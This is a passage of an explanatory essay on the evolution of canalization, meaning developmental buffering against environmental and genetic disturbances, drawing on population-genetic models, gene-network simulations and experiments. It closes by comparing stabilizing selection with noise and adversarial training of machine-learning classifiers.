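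Mutation raises the requirement further. Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*, derive an upper limit on the advantage of any buffering gene:

```
advantage  ≤  fitness load  −  mutation rate of the buffering gene
```

The fitness load is the share of fitness that the population loses to the disturbance. A buffering gene can restore at most that share, but mutations disable some copies of the gene in each generation. If they disable one copy in 100,000, they cancel about half of the 0.000019 advantage, and the required effective population size roughly doubles, to about 57,000.

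Rare disturbances can still produce strong selection if they are severe and affect the whole population at once. Suppose a condition removes 99.9% of an individual's fitness. If it affects one individual in 1,000 each generation, the load is about 0.001. If it affects the whole population in one generation in 1,000, the load is about 0.007. The second load is larger because long-term growth depends on the geometric mean of fitness across generations, which one disastrous generation lowers sharply. A population could therefore evolve more buffering against an occasional catastrophe than against a mild disturbance it meets every year, provided the buffering genes survive the intervals between catastrophes.

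### Buffering against mutations

The same reasoning applies to inherited variation, but here stabilizing selection removes the variation that makes buffering useful. *A population genetic theory of canalization* (Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian, 1997) models genes that reduce the average effect of mutations at other genes. Such a gene helps only the individuals that carry those mutations, so its advantage depends on how much genetic variation the population contains. Large populations, high mutation rates and traits affected by many genes favour this kind of buffering, called genetic canalization.

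Stronger stabilizing selection makes each mutation more harmful but rarer in the population. Suppose a harmful version of a gene arises by mutation in one copy in 100,000 per generation, in a species with one copy of each gene. If it reduces fitness by 1%, it builds up to a frequency of about one in 1,000. If it reduces fitness by 10%, it reaches only about one in 10,000. The load, or average loss of fitness, is 0.00001 in both cases, so buffering against the more harmful mutation brings no greater benefit.

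Wagner and colleagues find that very strong stabilizing selection can leave too little genetic variation for selection on canalization to work. They therefore predict that the traits most important to fitness are not necessarily the most canalized. Selection does not reduce environmental variation, because the weather still varies in the next generation however strong selection was.

The limit Proulx and Phillips derived can be used to compare sources of disturbance. The table uses an assumed mutation rate of one in 100,000 per gene.

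| Source of disturbance | Greatest possible advantage of a buffering gene |
|---|---|
| Mutations in one gene, with one copy per individual | 0 |
| Mutations in 100 genes that act independently | about 0.001 |
| Poorly adapted genes from migrants, 1% of the population per generation | about 0.01 |
| Temperature variation in the example above, with b1 = 1 | about 0.025 |

A gene that buffers only one other gene gains no advantage, because mutation is as likely to disable it as the gene it protects. Selection for a gene that buffers 100 others could overcome drift in a population of about 2,000, though only a perfect buffer would gain the full advantage of 0.001. Proulx and Phillips suggest that migration may explain many canalized gene networks, since migrants bring in unsuitable genes more often and more predictably than mutation does. Protection against mutations could then be a by-product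 of buffering against migrants' genes.

Experiments also supported environmental canalization better than genetic canalization. Hermisson and Wagner describe Australian blowflies in which a mutation for insecticide resistance at first disrupted development, making the left and right sides of the body less alike. In later generations, selection favoured other genes that reduced this disruption. They found no convincing proof of adaptive genetic robustness in the experiments available in the early 2000s.

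Selection for robustness to one kind of genetic disturbance can even make a trait more sensitive to another. According to theoretical work that de Visser and colleagues review, when many genes contribute to a trait, robustness tends to evolve against mutations in the genes that mutate most often. This can reduce robustness to mutations in the other genes, and the trait as a whole often becomes less robust.

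### Can the sensitivities change separately?

The argument from b1 and b2 assumes that a mutation can change one sensitivity without changing the other. Suppose instead that both pass through a shared mechanism that multiplies them by m, so that b1 = m·c1 and b2 = m·c2. With a = 0, mean log fitness becomes:

```
mean log fitness  =  −m² × ( c1²σ1² + c2²σ2² ) / (2ω²)
```

If salinity never varies, σ2² is zero, but selection still favours a smaller m because temperature varies. Halving m halves both sensitivities, so the population also gains protection against changes in salinity, which it has never met.

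Proulx and Phillips give the example of an insect whose larvae grow at different rates at different temperatures. If all larvae turned into pupae at the same age, adult size would vary, but changing the timing can keep it constant. Feedback could control this timing. A larva that pupated on reaching a certain size would also compensate for poor food or anything else that slowed its growth. It would not be protected against a chemical that interfered with the signal to pupate.

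*Gene network robustness as a multivariate character* (2021) used simulations to test how independently sensitivities to different disturbances can evolve. Each individual had a network of six genes, and selection favoured particular levels of gene activity. The researchers also selected for higher or lower robustness to early environmental disturbances, late environmental noise and genetic changes, and for greater or lesser stability of gene activity. Selection on any one of these traits changed all the others, by 10% to 100% as much as the selected trait. All the sensitivities in these networks were therefore linked, some much more closely than others.

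These simulations selected on robustness itself, a much more direct form of selection than Waddington described. Even so, some components of robustness could evolve much further than others. After 10,000 generations of selection in opposite directions, robustness to early environmental disturbances could differ by 11 orders of magnitude, while robustness to late noise and to genetic changes differed by a factor of roughly 20 to 55. Selection also increased the latter two kinds of robustness more slowly than it reduced them.

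In real organisms, some mechanisms buffer only part of the environmental variation. de Visser and colleagues cite work on fruit flies in which Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, buffered traits against the external environment but not against developmental noise. In another experiment, selection made the number of bristles on a fly's left and right sides more alike without reducing the differences between flies caused by their environments. However, a study of 262 limb traits in fetal mice found that traits with less developmental noise also tended to vary less with the external environment. Shared buffering could explain this correlation, but so could stronger selection on some traits or differences in the number of genes behind them.

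#### The effect of a cost

The simple model also ignores any loss of fitness from buffering itself. If a buffering gene reduced fitness by 0.00002 in every generation, the loss would exceed the average gain of 0.000019 from halving sensitivity to the rare temperature variation. Selection would then remove the gene, whereas without the loss the population might keep it by chance. Such losses therefore tend to restrict buffering to disturbances that are common or severe. The exception is a mechanism shared between common and rare disturbances, because its benefit against the common ones can outweigh the loss, and any protection against the rare ones requires no further loss.

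Environmental canalization may be incomplete because buffering genes do harm elsewhere in the body. Wagner and colleagues find that if they do as much harm as ordinary mutations that affect fitness, they can spread only under very strong stabilizing selection. A second explanation they consider is that mutations that improve the buffering of a trait tend to change the trait itself. This would limit canalization regardless of the strength of stabilizing selection, which they report is inconsistent with experimental data.

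### Canalization in simulated gene networks

The models so far assume that a buffering gene can arise. Gene-network simulations can test this, because in them any buffering must come from the way the genes regulate one another. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic simulated 5,000 individuals for 10,000 generations. Each had six genes and a table W showing how strongly each gene raised or lowered the activity of the others. Starting from a low level, the activities S developed over 16 steps:

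```
S at the next step  =  f( W × S at this step )
```

The S-shaped function f keeps each activity between 0 and 1. The environment never changed, so the only disturbances were genetic. The researchers measured canalization by mutating each genotype 100 times and recording how much each gene's activity varied.

In the standard simulation, stabilizing selection favoured an activity of 0.5 in two of the genes, and the other four were free to evolve. The two selected genes did not become well buffered, although Waddington's argument gives reason to expect that they would. After 10,000 generations, the effect of a random mutation on their activity still had a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with about 0.004 for the four free genes.

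The position of the optimum explains much of this result. At 0.5, a gene is on the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where a small change in regulation has a large effect. When selection favoured an activity of 0 or 1, the selected genes became strongly canalized. Near these extremes the curve is almost flat, and a gene can accumulate several regulators that all push it the same way, so losing one makes little difference. Many earlier simulations selected only for genes that were fully on or off, and Rünneburger and Le Rouzic conclude that the theoretical literature probably overestimates how generally genetic canalization evolves.

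Networks also became more robust by losing connections. If a gene's own activity did not matter for fitness, evolution tended to reduce its influence on the selected genes, so mutations in it did less harm. This was possible only when some genes were not under direct selection. When selection favoured intermediate activity in all six genes, hardly any canalization evolved.

Raising the rate and size of mutations increased canalization more than most changes to the network's structure did. Across the range tested, the typical effect of a mutation fell from about 0.03 to 0.0005, mainly in the free genes. This agrees with the population-genetic theory, in which more frequent and more harmful disturbances create stronger selection for buffering. The standard mutation rate was set close to the highest known estimates to speed up the simulations. Lower rates gave similar but weaker patterns.

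All these simulations also selected against networks whose activity kept cycling instead of settling. This selection alone produced highly canalized networks, and adding stabilizing selection for an activity of 0.5 made them less canalized on average. Robustness to mutations can therefore evolve without selection for a particular trait value, because development has to reach a stable state.

### Robustness that comes with the structure

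Enzymes are the classic case of buffering that may arise without selection for buffering itself. The output of a chain of chemical reactions often rises with the activity of an enzyme and then levels off. Suppose that output equals E/(E + 1), where E is the enzyme's activity. Halving E from 1 to 0.5 lowers output by a third, but halving E from 9 to 4.5 lowers output by only 9%. Selection for high output alone would move a population towards the flat part of the curve, where most changes in enzyme activity do little harm.

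The geneticist Sewall Wright used this argument in 1929 to explain why one working copy of a gene is often enough. He was disputing R. A. Fisher's view that selection had favoured such protection directly. Later theory strongly supported Wright, though Hermisson and Wagner think the question is less settled than most biologists assume. On Wright's account, the protection applies to anything that halves the enzyme's activity, including a chemical the population has never met, but it doesn't help if the raw material for the reaction runs out.

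A model of the gene network that divides fruit-fly embryos into segments gives a similar result. The first version that produced the correct pattern of gene activity also tolerated large changes in its settings and starting conditions, although no one had selected it for robustness. But de Visser and colleagues mention later, unpublished work suggesting that less robust networks may have evolved first, so selection could have improved the buffering afterwards.

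*Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) describes a form of buffering in the rules by which genes switch each other on and off. A rule is canalizing if one input can fix the outcome regardless of the others. For example, a gene may be active if A is active, or if B and C both are. While A is active, changes in B and C have no effect, whether they come from a mutation, a familiar stress or a new one. Nearly all the rules in 122 published network models are canalizing, although random rules are less likely to be canalizing the more inputs they have. Kadelka suggests that evolution may favour rules that make networks stable, but how well this mathematical property predicts buffering in real organisms remains to be tested.

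## What do organisms and simulated populations do in conditions new to them?

Some traits become more variable when organisms meet unfamiliar conditions. This can happen even if no buffering has evolved, though biologists often take it as evidence that buffering works only in familiar conditions. There is also evidence that some robustness extends beyond the disturbances it evolved under, but few experiments can measure how far.

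### Flies under stress

In classic experiments in the 1950s, Waddington exposed developing fruit flies to heat, and some of them grew wings without crossveins, the short veins that link the long ones. He then bred from the affected flies over many generations and obtained lines in which most flies lacked crossveins even without the heat. Richardson and colleagues point out in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013) that this response to breeding shows that the trait had a genetic basis. The original flies must have carried inherited differences that had no visible effect at ordinary temperatures.

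Waddington did a similar experiment with ether vapour, which makes some fly embryos develop wing-like tissue in place of the halteres, the small organs that flies use for balance. As before, selection produced flies that developed this tissue without ether. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* (Paaby and Gibson, 2016) reports that Gibson and Hogness later traced part of this response to hidden differences in *Ubx*, a gene that controls how that part of the body develops.

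Rutherford and Lindquist (1998) studied a possible buffer against variation, the folding protein Hsp90, which stabilizes many proteins that carry signals inside cells. When they impaired Hsp90 in flies, a wide range of deformities appeared, and the type depended on the flies' other genes. *Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002) summarizes Rutherford and Lindquist's conclusion that Hsp90 buffers genetic and environmental variation except in extreme conditions, when the hidden differences appear and selection can act on them.

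A mutation can have a similar effect. Paaby and Gibson cite a 1958 study in which ordinary mice almost always had 18 or 19 whiskers of a certain kind on each side of the snout, while mice with the *Tabby* mutation had 12 to 20. The mutation changed the average and made the number much less consistent.

These experiments show that development hides many genetic differences in ordinary conditions and that a strong disturbance can expose them. They don't show that unfamiliarity is the cause, because the disturbances were severe as well as unusual. For example, if heat damages more proteins than the available Hsp90 can handle, buffering fails because of the amount of damage. A familiar stress could cause that much damage if strong enough, and an unfamiliar one might cause hardly any.

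### A new diet for tadpoles

*Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation* used conditions closer to those in nature. The researchers collected eggs of the eastern spadefoot, a North American toad, from eight clutches in Indiana and raised the tadpoles in 256 small containers, keeping siblings together. Half the containers received fish pellets, which resemble the species' usual diet of detritus, and half received brine shrimp, which the researchers treat as a new food. Each container held either three tadpoles (low competition) or eight (high competition). Food was unlimited, so crowding did not make the tadpoles go hungry.

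The researchers estimated heritability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Siblings share about half of their genes, so the estimate is twice the share of variation between families. A heritability of 0.66 means that about a third of the variation was between families. If the new diet exposed hidden genetic differences, heritability should be higher on shrimp.

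| Trait | Low competition, usual diet | Low competition, shrimp | High competition, usual diet | High competition, shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A shrimp diet raised the heritability of body size, gut length and jaw muscle area under high competition but lowered it under low competition. The heritability of tail depth showed the reverse pattern, though the researchers describe tail depth as largely unaffected by diet or competition.

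The shrimp diet exposed variation at one density and hid it at the other, so buffering does not simply fail in new conditions. Both densities were within or close to the natural range, so the diet's effect depended on a fairly ordinary feature of the tadpoles' surroundings. The researchers suggest that the two stresses together may disrupt development in a way that neither does alone, while a milder stress may limit growth in all families and make them more alike.

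The individual figures are uncertain because the tadpoles came from only eight families. The study reports extremely small p-values, but they come from comparing 10,000 simulated resamplings of the data for each treatment, and with that many resamplings almost any difference looks significant. Heritability is also a share of total variation, so it can rise because other sources of variation have shrunk.

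### Hidden variation without buffering

Genetic variation in a trait can increase in a new environment even when buffering has not failed. In *The population genetic theory of hidden variation and genetic robustness* (2004), Hermisson and Wagner modelled a trait under stabilizing selection whose genes have different effects in different environments. Genetic variation increased when the environment changed, whether or not the trait had been canalized, and even when the trait was just as robust in the new environment as in the old one.

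This happens because selection has removed many of the mutations that affect the trait in usual conditions. Suppose four kinds of mutation arise equally often in a species with one copy of each gene. The first kind shifts the trait by one unit in both usual and new conditions, the second only in usual conditions, the third only in new conditions, and the fourth in neither. Selection keeps the mutations that affect the trait in usual conditions at a frequency of 0.1%, while the others drift up to 1%. A rare mutation adds roughly its frequency times the square of its effect to the variance of the trait.

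| Effect in usual conditions | Effect in new conditions | Frequency | Variance added in usual conditions | Variance added in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Genetic variance rises more than fivefold in the new conditions. But a new mutation has a one-in-two chance of affecting the trait in each environment, so development is equally buffered in both. If the population had evolved in the new environment and then moved to the original one, its variance would have risen by the same amount.

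The effects of real genes depend on conditions. Paaby and Gibson describe a study of nematode worms that looked for genetic differences that affect gene activity. Of the 308 differences that acted on distant genes, 59% had an effect only at certain temperatures, compared with 8% of the 188 that acted on nearby genes.

Researchers can separate buffering from this filtering effect by studying new mutations, which selection has not yet sorted. Richardson and colleagues did this in yeast with *HTZ1*, a gene for one of the proteins that package DNA. If *HTZ1* were a buffer, mutations should have larger effects on average in cells without it. According to Paaby and Gibson, removing the gene exposed the effects of some new mutations and hid those of others to an equal degree. A gene like this could still look like a buffer in a natural population, because selection would already have removed many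 of the mutations whose effects show when the gene is working.

Richardson and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no one had yet shown any particular gene product to increase robustness against naturally occurring mutations. Hsp90 was their most prominent example of a gene product whose loss exposes hidden variation, but that is a different and weaker finding. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues still describe buffer genes as a hypothesis in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (2024).

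Simulation results can be misread in the same way. *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* (2023) compared a full model of development with simpler versions. After a change of environment, genetic variance rose most in the full model, and the paper infers from this that the full model was the most robust. Robust development allows hidden mutations to accumulate, but Hermisson and Wagner's result means that the size of the rise alone can't show how robust a system is.

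### What a fair test would need

Paaby and Gibson argue that proving canalization requires more field studies of how variance changes between conditions and, better still, comparisons of closely related species that live in different ways. Spadefoots allow such a comparison. In the related genus *Spea*, a shrimp diet can turn tadpoles into carnivores with large jaw muscles and short guts. But selection has favoured this response because *Spea* benefits from changing shape when shrimp are available, whereas a test of buffering needs a trait whose best value stays the same.

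An experiment could start with many copies of one ancestral population. Some would evolve with variable temperature and constant salinity, and others with both held constant. In every population, selection would favour the same value of the trait. The researchers would then expose all of them to changes in both temperature and salinity and measure how far the trait moved. The main explanations of buffering predict different results for the populations that had met variable temperature:

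| Explanation | Sensitivity to temperature, compared with constant populations | Sensitivity to salinity, compared with constant populations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection reduces each sensitivity separately | Lower | About the same |
| One mechanism buffers against both | Lower | Lower |
| Buffering comes from the structure of development | About the same | About the same |

Other populations with variable salinity and constant temperature would show whether the result also holds in reverse. The temperature and salinity changes would have to harm the ancestor equally, or the effect of severity could be mistaken for that of familiarity. Raising the same genotypes in every condition would also avoid Hermisson and Wagner's objection, because the researchers could measure each genotype's response without relying on how many hidden mutations each population had accumulated.

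Measuring variance only once would not be enough to identify the mechanism, because low variance may mean either that development corrects disturbances quickly or that the disturbances had little effect, as Mitteroecker and Stansfield (2021) point out in *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form*. They therefore used repeated measurements of the same people as they grew. Variance in face and skull size fell by half in the first five years of life, which they attribute, based on their model, to strong correction of deviations. The frontal sinuses, air spaces behind the forehead, showed no sign of this correction. This method can still mislead, because a child mistakenly measured as too large will seem to return towards normal at the next visit.

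### One kind of robustness or several?

The opposing view is that a system robust to one kind of disturbance tends to be robust to others. The congruence hypothesis applies this view to mutations, proposing that genetic robustness evolves as a by-product of environmental robustness. Selection to reduce the effects of mutations is usually weak, while selection to reduce the effects of a variable environment can be strong. If the stronger selection also produces robustness to mutations, the buffering is not limited to the disturbance that selected for it.

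Ancel and Fontana (2000) simulated the evolution of RNA, a molecule that folds into shapes. Heat makes a molecule switch between its most stable shape and others that need only slightly more energy. Selection favoured sequences that spent more time in the best shape. These sequences also tended to keep that shape after a mutation, until so few mutations changed it that evolution stopped. Stability against heat and mutations rose together because both depended on how much more stable one shape was than the others.

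Meiklejohn and Hartl extended the idea in their 2002 article "A single mode of canalization". Researchers still debate whether real organisms work this way. *A Single Basis for Developmental Buffering of Drosophila Wing Shape* (2006) describes a long dispute over whether the process that buffers against genetic and environmental variation also buffers against random events in development. Theorists usually favour a single process because the same models produce both kinds of buffering.

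#### Yeast with missing genes

The broadest evidence comes from yeast. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, used existing data on thousands of strains, each missing a different gene, and compared three measures:

- Environmental robustness depended on the number of conditions in which the strain grew poorly.
- Genetic robustness depended on how many second mutations killed or weakened the strain.
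- Robustness to random variation depended on how much the shapes of individual cells differed in a single environment.

Strains that did badly in many environments also tended to do badly with many second mutations. Across 4,656 strains, the rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the strains identically. Two sets of measurements of environmental robustness, from different laboratories, also had a correlation of only 0.39 with each other, so much of the mismatch between environmental and genetic robustness may be measurement error. The correlations between environmental robustness and random variation were weaker, at 0.18 and 0.22.

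Some of the test conditions used small-molecule inhibitors, chemicals that block a particular protein, which is much like deleting its gene. This similarity does not fully explain the correlation, which fell only to 0.34 when Lehner removed all of these conditions.

A strain can also do badly in every test because it is generally unhealthy. Losing a gene that cells need for growth could reduce tolerance of heat, salt and further mutations, even if the gene had no special role in buffering. Lehner's measure of random variation helps somewhat because it is based on the consistency of cell shape rather than on growth. In *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2008), Levy and Siegal had used such shape data to identify more than 300 gene products whose loss made cells more variable.

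Lehner's data show what genes do now, which may not be why selection favoured them. *Power provides protection* (2017) notes that about two fifths of single-gene deletions in yeast have no detectable effect in standard laboratory conditions. Its possible explanations for genetic robustness include congruence, direct selection, and robustness arising as a by-product of other traits. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* (2007) argues for direct selection.

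The yeast data also don't separate conditions yeast has met before from conditions that are new to it. A researcher could put heat and sugar shortage in one group and synthetic drugs in the other, then check whether the same genes protect against both. This comparison still would not show whether exposure to the first group had caused protection against the second, because the strains all share the same evolutionary history.

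In animal embryos, robustness to one kind of disturbance also overlaps with robustness to others. *Potential contribution of intrinsic developmental stability toward body plan conservation* (2022) concludes that the phylotypic period, the stage when embryos of related species look most alike, is robust to random variation, mutations and environmental disturbance. The researchers caution that small genetic differences between their animals may have affected the measure of random variation. Selection could have made this stage robust to each disturbance separately.

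### Robustness without a favoured trait value

Siegal and Bergman questioned whether stabilizing selection is needed. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes that raised or lowered one another's activity. An individual survived only if its gene activity settled into a steady state within 100 steps. In some runs, selection also favoured a particular steady state, and in others any steady state was equally good.

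After 400 generations, robustness to mutations had evolved both with and without stabilizing selection, and about equally quickly. Without stabilizing selection, no pattern of gene activity had an advantage and the population's patterns drifted, but mutations still came to have less effect on each individual's pattern. Networks with more connections evolved greater robustness.

Some of this robustness might have evolved because parents with robust networks had more offspring that developed successfully. To remove this advantage, Siegal and Bergman let each pair of parents reproduce until it had one stable offspring, and robustness still evolved. Later simulations by Rünneburger and Le Rouzic are consistent with this result, since selection against unstable networks was enough to produce canalization.

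These networks became robust to mutations because of a general requirement that development reach a steady state. They could become robust to environmental disturbances in a similar way, but Siegal and Bergman did not test this. In each simulation, development always began from the same pattern of gene activity, and only mutations disturbed it.

### Simulated populations with different histories

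In *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013) simulated evolving populations and varied the number of environments each population met from one to six. Each individual met all of its population's environments during its life, and each environment had its own signal and best trait values. The populations usually had 100,000 individuals with 20 genes each, and evolved for 20,000 generations after becoming well adapted.

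The researchers then exposed each population to a signal new to it and counted the distinct combinations of trait values that appeared. The score for hidden variation was this count minus the count in a familiar environment. A population with 13 combinations in the new environment and 4 in the familiar one would score 9.

Each additional environment in a population's history lowered this score by about 4.5. Individuals with more environments to respond to used more of their gene network, so fewer mutations could build up without any effect. These populations also evolved larger networks, which can hold more hidden variation, but overall a more varied history left less variation for the new signal to expose.

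Stronger stabilizing selection had no detectable effect on hidden variation. It removed mutations that changed the traits in familiar environments, but even strong selection could not remove mutations that had no effect there. If the release of hidden variation measured a lack of buffering, these results would mean that varied experience improves buffering and strong selection does not.

The score counts differences between individuals, so it can fall because the population carries fewer mutations, even if each individual is as sensitive as before. Populations did contain fewer different gene networks as the number of environments rose. The best trait values also differed between environments, so selection favoured the ability to change. The study is good evidence that past environments affect what appears in a new one, but much weaker evidence about buffering.

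#### New combinations of old parts

Populations sometimes adapt quickly to a new environment if it resembles past ones in certain ways. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA molecules. One circuit had to turn on if exactly one of its first two inputs was on, or if exactly one of its last two was. This goal stayed fixed in some populations, while in others part of it changed every 20 generations, for example from "exactly one is on" to "both are the same". The overall structure of the goal stayed the same.

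Parter and colleagues then mixed equal numbers from the two kinds of population and gave the mixed population a new goal. The table shows how often the descendants of the populations with changing goals took over.

| New goal | RNA molecules | Logic circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | 68% | 75% |
| One part never met before | No clear advantage | 70% |
| Randomly chosen goal | – | About 50% |

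The advantage extended to goals the populations had not encountered before, but circuits lost it when the new goal lacked the familiar structure. Circuits also lost their adaptability within a few tens of generations after the goal stopped changing if selection even slightly favoured smaller circuits.

Parter and colleagues measured how quickly mutation and selection could produce a new form. This ability differs from buffering, in which a trait keeps its old form when conditions change, and the two can conflict. The populations with a constant goal were more robust to mutations, while those with changing goals had evolved positions in the genome where a single mutation could switch a whole part from one familiar form to another.

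#### Too close a fit to the past

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) examined when this kind of adaptability evolves. The researchers simulated gene networks that produced patterns representing imaginary insects with different combinations of features such as wings, antennae and a tail. Eight patterns formed a family built from the same parts. Selection favoured three of them in turn, and the researchers then checked which patterns the networks could produce from random starting conditions.

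The networks' output depended strongly on how quickly the favoured pattern changed. When it changed every two generations, the networks settled on a compromise that matched none of the three favoured patterns. When it changed very slowly, they produced only the first favoured pattern. At intermediate rates, they produced all three and, less often, three others from the same family, but they did not produce all eight at any rate.

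The networks first became better at producing both past and unseen patterns, then kept improving on past patterns while getting worse at unseen ones. Small random changes in the favoured pattern delayed this decline but did not prevent it. A fitness penalty for strong connections between genes did prevent it. A penalty on the number of connections worked best, as a similar one can in machine learning, and the networks then produced all eight patterns in the family. If the penalty was too high, the networks ended up no better than when they started.

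Selection in past environments can therefore make a population either more or less able to produce forms it has never needed, depending on what else affects fitness. As in Parter and colleagues' work, the unseen patterns were new combinations of familiar parts, and the test was whether development could produce them. Neither study shows whether an existing trait would stay constant under an unfamiliar stress.

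### How much depends on experience?

Selection can buffer a trait against disturbances a population has never met, especially when they cause a familiar kind of damage. If a new chemical unfolds proteins as heat does, the same folding machinery would act on them, even if no ancestor had encountered the chemical. Such buffering is least likely when a new disturbance affects a process that no familiar disturbance affects, because selection has had no opportunity to protect that process.

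We don't know how often new disturbances fall into each group. The yeast correlations suggest considerable overlap between the genes that protect against different disturbances, but the correlations are far from perfect even after allowing for measurement error. The release of hidden variation can't answer this question, because it would occur with or without narrow buffering.

Past exposure to a disturbance doesn't guarantee buffering against it either. Mutations arise in every population in every generation, yet Hermisson, Hansen and Wagner (2003) found that stabilizing selection does not, in general, buffer a trait against their effects.

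## How far does the comparison between training and selection hold?

In a simple linear model, training on random noise and stabilizing selection follow the same equation. Both reduce sensitivity to the disturbances that occur and do not act on sensitivity to others. The comparison is less exact for adversarial training, deep networks and real organisms, so narrow transfer in image classifiers is only weak evidence about biology.

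### The exact match

Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, and its loss is the squared error. Let r be its error on an unmodified example. Now add random noise ξ to the inputs, with an average of zero and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the noise varies in each input and how far it moves together in different inputs. The error becomes r + w·ξ, and the average loss is:

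```
E[ (r + w·ξ)² ]  =  r² + 2r × E[w·ξ] + E[(w·ξ)²]  =  r² + wᵀΣw
```

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same as training on unmodified inputs with an added penalty, wᵀΣw.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a similar result for neural networks when the noise is small and equally strong in every input. The penalty is the variance of the noise times the sum of the squared derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. The derivation also produces a term with second derivatives, but Bishop showed that this term is zero for the best network. For a linear model, the result holds for noise of any size because the second derivatives are zero.

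If the noise in two inputs is independent, the penalty has one part for each. The selection model for a trait with sensitivities b1 and b2 to temperature and salinity has the same form once its mean log fitness is multiplied by −2ω²:

```
training:    average loss   =  r²  +  w1²σ1²  +  w2²σ2²
selection:   fitness lost   =  a²  +  b1²σ1²  +  b2²σ2²
```

When σ2² is zero, w2 adds nothing to the noise penalty and b2 does not reduce fitness, so neither training nor selection constrains sensitivity to the second variable.

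Disturbances that always occur together can leave a less obvious gap in robustness. Suppose the temperature and salinity of a population's water always rise and fall by the same amount. A trait with a sensitivity of 3 to temperature and −3 to salinity then stays constant, because the two effects cancel. If salinity later rises by one unit on its own, the trait falls by three units. The population has experienced variation in both conditions, but never in one without the other. A linear model trained on perfectly correlated noise has the same weakness.

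No one appears to have published this comparison. It combines Bishop's result with a standard kind of selection model from a separate literature. It holds only under strict assumptions, including that the trait responds linearly to its environment and has the same best value in every environment.

### Random conditions and worst cases

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change it can find, while a natural population faces whatever weather, food and accidents occur. The most harmful change can have a much larger effect than a random one when many values can vary at once. A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the most harmful change typically moves a linear model's output about 55 times (√3,072) as far as random noise of the same Euclidean length.

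Selection should therefore protect less completely than adversarial training within familiar conditions, because the most harmful combinations almost never occur. Its protection should also weaken more gradually outside those conditions. Natural variation has no fixed limit like 8/255, and a population used to mild winters occasionally meets a severe one. Selection is therefore less likely to produce anything like the threshold filters that made MNIST classifiers fail just past the perturbation size used in training.

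Training on random distortions resembles selection more closely than adversarial training does. Gulshad and Smeulders' results with random distortions suggest wider transfer than many adversarial tests do, although their distortions were mild and some of the unseen ones resembled those used in training. But parasites and predators are more like an adversary, because they evolve in response to their victims' defences.

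### Buffers that act on many disturbances

An organism can sometimes protect a trait from several stresses at once, as when one mechanism buffers it against changes in both temperature and salinity.

Halving all the weights and the constant of a linear classifier does not make it more robust. If its margin is 5 and an attack can reduce that margin by 10, halving changes these numbers to 2.5 and 5, and the attack still succeeds. A well-buffered trait can ideally stay the same in every environment, but a classifier must remain sensitive to the differences between a cat and a dog.

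Networks can still have broader protection. The penalty on output changes lowers sensitivity relative to the differences between classes, though it helped much less against a wide range of attacks than against a few. Purification defences try to remove a disturbance before classification.

General repair and feedback should therefore make organisms more robust to unfamiliar conditions than the two-variable model predicts. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the correlations in yeast could reflect differences in general health as well as shared buffering.

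### One model and a whole population

Gradient descent calculates how to change every weight in a model and can follow even a very small slope. Selection can act on a useful mutation only after it arises, and chance can outweigh a small advantage. Organisms may therefore remain sensitive to some rare but familiar conditions even where gradient descent would remove that sensitivity.

Protection can also decay differently in networks and populations. A network's weights stay fixed once developers stop training it, but mutations continue to alter a population. If most mutations that affect b2 increase it, the trait will become more sensitive to salinity over time while salinity is constant, so neutral drift can steadily reduce protection.

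A population has an advantage over a single network because its members differ. If a new chemical kills most individuals, a few may survive and pass on their resistance, so the population can adapt quickly even though the typical individual had no protection. Population survival is therefore a poor measure of transfer. A researcher would need to measure how much the trait changes in individuals on first exposure.

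### When protection against one disturbance does harm elsewhere

The noise penalty can make a model more sensitive to a disturbance left out of training. Suppose two inputs both equal the number a linear model must predict. Any weights that add up to 1 predict it perfectly, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If training adds noise only to the first input, the best weights become 0 and 1. Noise in the second input then causes four times as much squared error as it would with equal weights, since 1² is four times 0.5². This is a simple version of the feature conflicts in image classifiers.

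The selection model has no such conflict, because the trait does not need to respond to anything. Selection for stability in variable temperatures does not increase sensitivity to salinity, which is left to drift. On this difference alone, narrow buffering should harm organisms less than narrow training harms networks.

Real traits can also involve trade-offs. A plant that times its flowering by both temperature and day length might evolve to rely more on day length if temperatures became erratic, which would make it more vulnerable to artificial light. *Degeneracy* (2010) makes the general point that selection can favour a component that creates new vulnerabilities, as long as the conditions it protects against are more frequent or more damaging than those it makes worse.

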